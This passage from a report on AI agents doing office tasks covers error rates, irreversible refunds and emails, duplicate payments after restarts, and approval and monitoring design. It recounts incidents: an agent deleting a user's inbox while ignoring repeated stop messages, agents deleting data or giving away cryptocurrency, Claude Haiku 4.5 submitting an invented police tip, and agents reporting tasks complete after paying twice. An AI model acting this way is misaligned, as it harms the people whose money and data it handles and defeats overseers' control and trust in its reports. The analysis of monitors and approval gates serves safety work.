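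Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. But the evidence was loose. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule predicted that the task length for 80% success would be 32% of the time horizon, while METR estimated 25%.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the risk change with task length:

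$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets how long a task an agent can manage. The risk per minute is constant if the shape $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values of $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, as he writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

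For a given time horizon, a falling risk means that tasks must be shorter to reach high reliability. An agent with a time horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 52 seconds if the risk were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if it fell with $k = 0.6$. Neither figure should be taken literally. Hamilton found that METR's own curve fitted about as well as his, and Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they give for 99% reliability. The data contain too few failures on very easy tasks to choose between them.

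A deeper problem is that these curves may not show what happens during a task, because the average risk can fall even when the risk in each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. In the first minute, the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, about 95% of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, and the average risk is 1.5%. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

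*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If tasks can differ in difficulty, a curve with a fitted shape below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running each task several times helps distinguish these cases in a way that a more precise fit doesn't, because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. This works only if the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work would be on its own.

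Zhao tested that assumption with chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. In three other experiments, one with a different model, the same steps also went wrong more often in the longer task.

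The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, these lists added only 144 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When Zhao gave the model the correct result at step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

These experiments used two open models and an artificial task without tools, so they don't show how large the effect is in office work. But if success rates really do fall faster than $p^n$, the experiments offer a better explanation than correlation, which is that the accuracy of each step, $p$, falls as the task gets longer. This would also fit Khanal and colleagues' finding that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% in short tasks to 25% in very long ones.

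Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the risk of failure falls during a task. Several of the strongest models showed signs of a rising risk, but only under the assumption that had failed in the experiments. Whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a real task is still unknown.

Even a settled answer would not apply directly to refunds, because METR scores whether the agent completed the task, and an agent that corrects its mistakes can still succeed. In the refund task, the agent could notice its mistake after the hundredth payment and finish with a correct list, but a hundred payments would already have gone out.

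### What compounds

These results are consistent with the claim that each new reading can raise the chance of at least one error, but they contradict the stronger claim that every step adds an equal, independent risk, so that long tasks almost always fail. If the other readings stay as reliable as before, a new reading raises the chance of an error by at most its own error rate. For example, if the refund agent needed a seventh system and one more reading that was wrong 5% of the time, the chance of an error would go from 22.6% to 26.5%, assuming errors are independent. Zhao's results suggest that the increase could be larger if the extra material also makes the other readings harder.

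The risk of a wrong reading grows steadily with the number of steps and boundaries, and a company can limit it by settling the riskiest readings first. The damage can grow much faster, because it depends on how many customers a wrong reading affects and whether the agent corrects it before the first payment. An agent that runs hundreds of searches and then drafts a report may be far less dangerous than one that pays 300 people based on a single wrong reading.

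## When a sent email or a payment cannot be undone

Once the refund agent has paid the wrong customers, correcting its customer list doesn't bring the money back. The company's remaining options depend on the kind of action, who received the money or message, and how soon somebody notices the mistake.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions and sent communications as irreversible, and puts some actions through outside services in a reversible group because those services allow reversal under certain conditions. A card refund fits both groups, since it is a financial transaction that the agent makes through an outside service. For office work, it is more useful to distinguish five degrees, according to the best remedy still available:

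| Degree | What someone can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellable | Stop the action during a reversal window, a limited time after commit | Cancelling a card refund straight after issuing it |
| Reversible by rule | Take it back under a bank's or network's rules, even if the recipient objects | A cardholder disputing a charge |
| Reversible by consent | Take it back if the recipient agrees | Asking for the return of a bank transfer sent to the wrong account |
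| Open only to compensation | Take a second action that offsets the first | Charging a customer again after refunding too much |
| Final | Nothing that restores the earlier position | A stranger has read confidential details |

An action can move down this table as time passes. A card refund is cancellable at first and soon open only to compensation.

Overpayments are also harder to correct than underpayments. If the agent refunds 40 cents instead of $40, the company can send the other $39.60 without asking anyone, but if the agent refunds $480, the company needs the customer's cooperation to get the extra $440 back.

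### Why restoring the agent undoes none of this

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at a given moment, so that the agent can resume from one after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the conversation and the agent's notes, but it doesn't undo a payment in a bank's records or an email in someone else's inbox, because the framework controls neither. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's documentation for its agent framework warns developers about this.

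Restoring an agent from a checkpoint saved before a payment can make it pay again, because its history then contains the instruction to pay but no record of the payment.

A restored agent can also regain an approval it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to just after the approval, and reuses the approval to delete another customer's data. Both of their attempts worked when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected the second use.

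### Email

Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for a few seconds before sending it and can't retrieve one that has already left. Beloit College describes the setting to its users as a time delay. The default delay is five seconds and the maximum is 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, there is no other way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

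A 30-second delay would barely help with the refund task, even if it applied to messages an agent sends through software. An agent sending one email per second would take just over five minutes to email 310 customers. By the time it finished and reported back to the manager, only about the last 30 emails could still be cancelled.

According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, its email service can delete a delivered message from recipients' mailboxes, even if they have read it (unless an administrator has turned this off), and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. But this form of recall works only within one organisation, which controls both mailboxes. Microsoft cites privacy and legal reasons for not extending it to outside recipients.

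Microsoft has since made a limited exception. Its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that recall between organisations would become available from mid-August 2026. The feature is off by default, and the recipient's organisation has to turn it on and add the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones before the sender tries to recall an email. Close business partners might arrange this, but a software company is unlikely to be on the trusted list of every dental practice it serves.

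Even a successful recall removes only the message. If the agent emails Harbor Dental's Denver practice about the Boston practice's account, the Denver office manager may read the email, forward it or copy out the details before the recall removes it. Microsoft notes that recall doesn't remove copies that a recipient forwarded manually. The company can compensate by apologising and asking her to delete the email, but it can't make her forget what she read.

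Organisations often sent messages to the wrong recipient before they had agents. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 6,521 valid notifications of personal data breaches in 2025, half of which arose because someone sent correspondence, including post as well as email, to the wrong recipient. In Guernsey, ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* reports that misdirected email was again the most common type of breach. In Australia, attacks caused most reported breaches, but emails to the wrong recipient made up 44% of those due to human error, according to figures from the law firm Sparke Helmore.

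These figures count reported breaches and give no total for correspondence sent, so they can't show whether an agent would make fewer mistakes than a person. But the Irish data do indicate which mistakes an agent would repeat, because an agent that correctly reads a wrong address from a record still writes to the wrong person. Of the 731 breaches notified under separate rules for electronic communications, 35% involved postal addresses recorded wrongly or out of date. Another 22% were messages sent to the wrong email address or phone number because staff had recorded the details wrongly.

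A disclosure that can't be undone may still do little harm. The DPC found that 55% of the breaches reported to it posed a low risk to the people concerned or none that it could identify. An email telling the wrong dental practice about a $40 refund would probably belong in that group, but one with a patient's records attached would not. If either email poses a risk to the people affected, EU law gives the organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator.

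### Money

Payment systems differ in who can reverse a payment and why. The main types compare roughly as follows:

| Type | Who can reverse it | Grounds | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | Fraud, a wrong amount, a duplicate charge, undelivered goods | Often about 120 days |
| Bank debit in the euro area | The payer, through their bank | None needed for an ordinary consumer debit | Eight weeks, or longer if the payer never authorised it |
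| Bank debit in the US | The company that collected the money | Listed errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days |
| Instant bank payment | Usually nobody without the recipient's agreement | The sender's bank can ask for the money back | No general right to reversal |
| Blockchain transfer | Nobody, though the recipient can send the money back | None | None |

US consumers also have separate rights to dispute debits they didn't authorise. But most of the stronger rights in the table belong to the person who paid. If an agent charges a customer twice, the customer can dispute the second charge. In the refund task, the company is sending the money, and it has no matching right to take back a card refund.

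Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says that a merchant has "a very short window" to cancel a card refund and must do so in the Dashboard, the website where staff manage payments. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* explains that software can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details. An agent that works through Stripe's software interface can therefore issue a card refund but can't cancel it, so a person has to notice the mistake and cancel the refund by hand.

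After the window closes, Stripe advises creating a new charge for the same amount, for example by sending the customer a payment link. If the agent had wrongly refunded 300 customers, the company would have to ask each of them to return $40. It could charge their stored cards without asking, but the customers could then dispute those charges and have them reversed under the card rules.

Stripe allows refunds only to the original payment method (*Refund and cancel payments*) and caps the amount, so a refund agent can't pay a stranger or pay a customer more than they paid. An agent that makes bank transfers has no such protection, because a wrong account number may belong to anyone.

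### Paying twice after a restart

An agent can choose the right customer and the right amount and still pay twice. Payment services guard against this with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to one intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first without paying again. This method suits ordinary software, which can store a request and resend it unchanged, better than a language model, which writes the request again and might change the key.

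Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. It generates a random reference number and makes the transfer, then crashes. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank's system finds no match for the new number, so the second transfer also goes through and Bob receives $1,000 in total. The researchers tested this with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

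A repeat payment was almost certain in this setup, because the restored agent still had the instruction to pay and no record of having paid. The test is more informative about the bank's duplicate check, which didn't stop the second payment. Zheng and colleagues also collected complaints from users of 12 agent frameworks and products, including complaints about emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. These complaints show that the problem occurs outside experiments, but not how often.

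An agent's own records may not show that an action was repeated. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested a CrewAI checkpointing feature that is documented as resuming without repeating completed work. After a failure, the feature ran a completed step again. CrewAI's internal counter still ended on the correct value because the framework had rebuilt it from the start, but a separate log recorded two outside effects.

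### When the first request is still on its way

An agent can also pay twice without a restart. If a payment request gets no reply, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or went through and the reply was lost. The sensible response is to check the list of recent payments and try again only if the payment isn't there.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested whether AI agents repeat a request after a fault, using nine recent models in 25,930 runs. The agents used simulated services for billing, email and other business tasks, and Li caused faults at chosen points. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was missing, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

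Li also proves that checking can't solve this problem by itself. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the first request has failed for good. In the other, it will go through after a delay of $\delta$. Suppose that in the first situation the agent always completes the task within time $T$, which it can do only by sending the request again. If the list of payments lags behind by up to $\lambda$, the agent always creates a duplicate in the second situation when

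$$\delta > T+\lambda$$

An agent that always finishes within 10 minutes and uses a list that can be two minutes out of date will pay twice whenever the first payment takes more than 12 minutes to go through. Waiting longer before the second attempt helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays in Li's tests ranged up to two hours, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than using idempotency keys.

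When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the agents attached one 98% of the time, and the duplicate rate across the tested models fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off the first request or changed it on the second. Keys don't help with a service that doesn't accept them, such as the email service in Li's original setup.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites Li's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol created duplicates in 65% of runs with a delayed request, while the newer GPT-6 Astra still did so in 25%. Agents also rarely noticed the duplicates. Across Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task 90% of the time.

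### Why duplicate checks miss some repeats and block valid payments

According to Liu and colleagues, resending a request is justified only if there is proof that the first attempt had no effect and never will, or if the service guarantees that it won't carry out a request with the original key twice. That guarantee doesn't cover a request resent with a new key.

In a test of whether models choose the right key on four software tasks, such as publishing a release, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the original key. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 decisions when the prompt listed no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when it also listed an invalid "Candidate recovery key". When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Stronger models therefore seem able to reuse a key they can see, but this doesn't help if a restart has removed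 the key from the agent's history.

*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that services keep idempotency keys for a limited time, and that the draft standard does not help a client determine whether its retries will fall within that time. If a service discards keys after 24 hours, an agent that crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday can send the original key and still pay twice.

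A company could ignore keys and compare what the requests do. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined how well this would work after failures that arose naturally in agents' own code. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, by writing blocks of code that each made several changes. Sometimes a block failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and continued. In 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the agent then did something harmful. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at 24.6%, plus or minus roughly 10 percentage points.

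In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an action. In the other 10, it deleted something it shouldn't have, such as the items already in a user's shopping cart, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A check that compared the content of each request with earlier ones would have matched every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 episodes, most of which involved no harm. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping, and few of the models were from 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents that issue refunds.

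In the refund task, a check for duplicates can also block legitimate payments. If the manager wants $40 refunded for each of a parent company's twelve subsidiaries, the agent should make twelve $40 refunds to the same company, but a check that compares the payer and the amount would block eleven of them. With emails, the check is more likely to miss a duplicate. A restarted agent will probably word its apology differently, so a check for identical text would let the second email through.

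Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model check each new request against a log of earlier ones, comparing the amount and recipient and ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps. They haven't built this system, and a model could mistake twelve valid refunds for repeats of a single refund.

Ordinary software could prevent many duplicate refunds by building each refund's key from the outage, the account and the original payment, because the key would stay the same however the agent phrased the request. But the key would still depend on how the agent interprets its instructions. Suppose the agent chooses the outage of 12 November, refunds 100 customers and crashes. After the restart, it interprets "last month" differently and chooses the outage of 30 November. The keys are now different, so the duplicate check does not stop a second refund to customers affected by both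 outages.

Tests of agents can also miss duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov cite research showing that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, accepts a duplicated refund. A company that chose its agent by such a score might discover the problem only after the agent had refunded a customer twice.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency with a paper value of about $450,000 after losing its record of what it owned. Its owner describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash). The agent had a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000, and its owner let it act freely. A stranger created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people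 who asked for money.

The transfer came about in five steps:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name in one of its tool calls exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash bypassed this step.
2. The owner started a new session. The agent's files on disk survived, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens, which appeared only in the old conversation.
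3. The owner told the agent to read its old transcripts. From these it picked up the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the fact that it already owned a large number of them.
4. Someone asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in another cryptocurrency, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own token.
5. The agent then checked its balance, took all 52 million tokens for the purchase, and sent them.

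The agent could have found the right amount by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance afterwards. It checked its balance only afterwards, in effect assuming that it had started with nothing.

The agent may instead have misplaced a decimal point. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended, which an error of three decimal places would produce. But the owner's account implies a similar ratio. The tokens were worth 1,500 times a $300 purchase if they were worth $450,000, or about 830 times at Sikder's lower valuation of about $250,000.

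The amount sent is better evidence. According to all the reports, the agent sent its entire holding. The owner's explanation accounts for this, whereas a misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence. The owner's version is therefore more likely, although it depends on one person's reconstruction.

The paper value overstates what anyone could have got for the tokens. It multiplies their number by the latest price, but selling 5% of a small token's supply drives the price down. The recipient reportedly made only about $40,000. The owner says publicity from the mistake brought in enough in trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

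The case best illustrates the third and fourth premises. Only the recipient could return the tokens, and no person looked at the transfer before it happened. The owner found out when people on the internet began tagging him. The case also illustrates the first premise, because the agent adopted one reading of its balance although the size of its purchase pointed to another. A $300 purchase could not plausibly have bought tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

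The case provides much less evidence about the second premise. The agent misread something once and acted on it in the next step, so there was no long chain of errors across several data domains. The owner was also experimenting to see what the agent would do with money, and most businesses would presumably give a refund agent less freedom.

### Who bears the loss

The owner of Lobstar Wilde bore the loss himself. Judging by *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), other users of agents may often have to do the same. The article describes a hypothetical agent that loses $10,000 on an unauthorised bet, and Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the user. This is too broad to apply to all agents, since contracts and consumer law may give some users a claim. But it is consistent with what Chandler Fang, founder of the startup T54,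 says in the same article, that the financial system can only pass liability back to a human.

A business may also be liable to its customers for its agent's errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fare refunds. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The chatbot only gave information, and one tribunal's decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but a company would probably find it at least as hard to deny responsibility for an agent that charged a customer twice.

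Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups, including T54, have proposed a way to share such losses, which Lichtenberg describes. It has three parts:

- A neutral account holds the agent provider's fee until someone verifies the work.
- The provider puts up collateral before its agent can use the customer's money.
- For riskier tasks, an underwriter charges a premium and repays the user if the agent fails.

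In the refund task, the first part would do little, because the provider's fee is probably small compared with $12,000 in mistaken refunds. Collateral or insurance could cover the loss, but the provider or underwriter would need to know how often the agent makes such mistakes, which the researchers expect to be the hardest part. A misreading that affects hundreds of customers, such as the wrong meaning of "active", is especially hard to price because a short trial of the agent may well not reveal it.

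## Why the action runs before a person reads the result

A mistaken refund is much harder to recover than to prevent, so it matters a lot when somebody first looks at the agent's work. Suppose the manager sends her request at 10:00 and goes into a meeting, and the agent then makes one payment or sends one email per second.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager sends the request |
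| 10:00 to 10:03 | The agent runs its queries and settles on its readings |
| 10:04 | The first refund goes out, which is the first commit |
| 10:09 | The last of 310 refunds goes out, and the agent starts on the emails |
| 10:14 | The last email goes out, and the agent writes its summary |
| 11:00 | The manager reads the summary |

By 10:03, the agent has chosen an outage, a meaning of "active" and a list of accounts. If one of these is wrong, the mistake exists before any money moves, but nobody sees it for another 57 minutes.

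A person reads the work in time if they see it before commit, or early enough in the reversal window to use what remains of it. For a single action, this means

$$t_{\text{read}} + d < t_{\text{commit}} + w$$

where $t_{\text{read}}$ is when the person starts reading and $t_{\text{commit}}$ is when the action takes effect. The delay $d$ is how long the person needs to spot the mistake and stop or cancel the action, and $w$ is the length of the reversal window, which is zero if nobody can cancel.

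Each action has its own deadline for being stopped, so a person may stop only some of them in time. If the manager looked in at 10:07 and needed a minute to notice the wrong outage and stop the agent, about 240 refunds would already have gone out, but she would still prevent the other 70 and all 310 emails.

A chatbot's answer, by contrast, does nothing until someone acts on it. If the manager had asked a chatbot which customers to refund, the same wrong list would have stayed on her screen until somebody entered the refunds. That person might have recognised a customer who never lost service, or might have copied the list without thinking. An agent waits for a person only if a developer has added an approval step. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of programs that run on a schedule, which have no one to ask.

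### What each approver can see

A company can ask for approval at several points in the run. What the approver can notice depends on how much the agent has already decided and how many of those decisions appear on the screen.

| What the person approves | When | What they might see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | 10:00, before the queries | Find last month's outage, refund each active customer $40, email them | The readings, because the agent hasn't made them yet |
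| A list | 10:03, after the queries | The outage of 12 November, and 310 customers with amounts and email addresses | Customers who should be on the list but aren't |
| Each action | 10:04 onwards, 620 times | Refund 4000 to Harbor Dental | Which outage the agent used, and how it chose the account |
| The final report | 11:00 | 310 active customers refunded for the outage of 12 November | Any wrong choice of account that the summary leaves out |

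The final report might well reveal the mistake, since the manager would see the wrong date. By then the money has gone.

A manager who must approve each action can stop it before it runs, but she can still miss the error. Suppose the company has gained a third customer called Harbor Dental, in Austin, and the agent picks the Denver practice when only Boston lost service. The manager is asked to approve a $40 refund to Harbor Dental. The amount is right and she recognizes the name from the outage, so she approves. The prompt doesn't show that the agent chose this account from three candidates. Crosley, who writes about software agents, calls this "evidence loss", because the user sees the requested action without the proof that would make it reasonable.

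Adding a line to the prompt, such as "three accounts have this name, and the incident log lists only Boston", could prevent this mistake. The software can add that line only if the agent or its search tool recorded the other candidates, and agents often record only the one they chose.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. Plans and previews of file changes give the most, but the agent must run its queries before a plan for this refund can show the manager the customers and the outage date.

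That makes 10:03 the best moment to ask, because the agent has made most of its readings and no money has moved. Even then, the manager would have trouble noticing who was missing from the list, such as the customers who cancelled because of the outage. The list would therefore also need to state the rule that produced it.

### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much supervision agents get in real use, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. Claude judged each call from its context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

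The 73% may include calls that no person approved. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. Anthropic also notes that a customer may have people check the agent's output at a later stage that the API data don't cover, which would raise the true share. "In some way" could also include someone who typed the request and then left, so the refund manager might count as a human in the loop at 10:04, when she is in her meeting.

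People were involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides better evidence about individual users because Anthropic can follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

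Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

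Watching an agent work suits programming because a person can usually test the code and restore an earlier version, but the researchers warn that this approach may not carry over to other fields. It works poorly for refunds. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and at one payment per second the refund agent could pay 45 customers in that time. Someone watching would have to notice from a stream of account numbers that the agent had the wrong outage.

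Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, and argues that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. For the refund task, this argument supports a single approval just before the first payment, because that is the last point when a person can prevent all of the harm.

The data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half involve software engineering. Business uses such as finance and customer service each made up only a few percent of calls, so the study is weak evidence of how companies supervise refund agents today.

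### Why 0.8% of calls is not 0.8% of workflows

An agent that runs 50 queries and then sends one email takes an irreversible action on every run, even though only one of its 51 calls (about 2%) is irreversible.

To convert a share of calls into a share of runs, one needs two more numbers. If runs average $m$ calls, and those that include any irreversible calls average $a$ of them, then

$$\text{share of runs with an irreversible call} = \frac{0.008\,m}{a}$$

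The answer varies enormously with values that are all believable:

| Average calls per run | Irreversible calls per affected run | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8% |
| 50 | 1 | 40% |
| 125 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 4% |

The 0.8% can also make irreversible work look more widespread than it is, as the last row shows. A single run of the refund task would contribute 620 payments and emails, as many as 620 separate runs that each send one message.

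Anthropic can't supply the missing numbers because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, which it names as a gap for the industry to close. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. The two headline figures can't be combined either, because multiplying 0.8% by the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement would assume that people are no more likely to supervise an email to a customer than a database search. Companies probably supervise the email more closely, but the figures don't show this.

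### Approval fatigue

Approval works only if the person approving pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are fatigued. If 95% of the actions an agent proposes are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 95% of them. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to insert known mistakes among the prompts and check whether people catch fewer of them as they review more prompts.

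Incident reports give a little more support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The study concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. But such reports leave out the cases where a prompt worked, so they can't show how often people catch mistakes.

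In the refund task, the manager would have to answer 620 prompts to approve each action. At five seconds each, this takes about 52 minutes and leaves no time to look anything up.

A common remedy is to sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that rates each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone can undo it. The gate always blocks dangerous actions, always allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. With this gate, the manager would no longer be prompted to approve searches, but the 620 actions would remain, because every one of them moves money or sends a message. Grouping those actions would help much more, because they all come from one list, which she can approve once.

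Anthropic addresses fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions that could do real damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* concluded in May 2026 that no commercial product had adopted screening that adapts to risk, but auto mode looks very close to it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

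In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same mistake is easy to make in the refund task, because the manager asked for refunds, although not for these particular ones.

The second model's input also doesn't show where a target came from. It includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tools' outputs, which might contain hostile instructions, and the agent's own explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. The input would therefore include a refund to the Denver practice but not the search result listing three practices. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff, and says the model can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a query from one it made up.

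An incident in Anthropic's log closely resembles the errors discussed here. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Auto mode is supposed to block this because the user never named that job. The manager never named any of the 310 accounts either, so if the second model applied the rule strictly, it would block every refund. After three blocks in a row, auto mode would stop and ask a person, or end the run if nobody was available. If the second model accepted her general request as permission, it would let all 310 refunds through. Either way, it couldn't distinguish the customers who should get refunds from those who shouldn't.

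Automated permission systems are known to handle ambiguous requests poorly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test called AmPermBench, in which these systems missed some of the cases where an agent exceeded its authority after a deliberately ambiguous prompt.

### An inbox deletion that its owner watched

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, watched an agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, which ran on her own computer and took instructions through a chat app. According to her account, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she had told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces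 earlier context with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop again. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She ran to the computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed all the agent's processes there, according to her later exchange with the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

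Yue saw the commands as they ran, so she could have saved at least some of the emails if she had been able to stop the agent at once. Her problem was $d$ in the formula above, which included her run to the computer. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may also have had that long to recover any emails the agent only moved there.

Both of her safeguards depended on the model. The request to wait for approval was a sentence in the agent's history, and compaction removed it. If the software had required her approval for each deletion, losing that sentence wouldn't have mattered. Her stop messages were also text, which the model could ignore, whereas killing the process works whatever the model does.

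A person may be too slow to use even a working stop button. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes how a coding agent took nine seconds to delete data belonging to PocketOS, which makes car rental software. The company's founder was monitoring the agent and could do nothing to stop it.

The inbox case is good evidence that a person can watch an agent without controlling it, but it isn't a clear case of compounded misreadings. As far as Yue's account shows, the agent worked in one data domain, and the trouble began with a lost instruction, not with a wrong name or date that later steps built on.

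### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In an automated test at Anthropic, it had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

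Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

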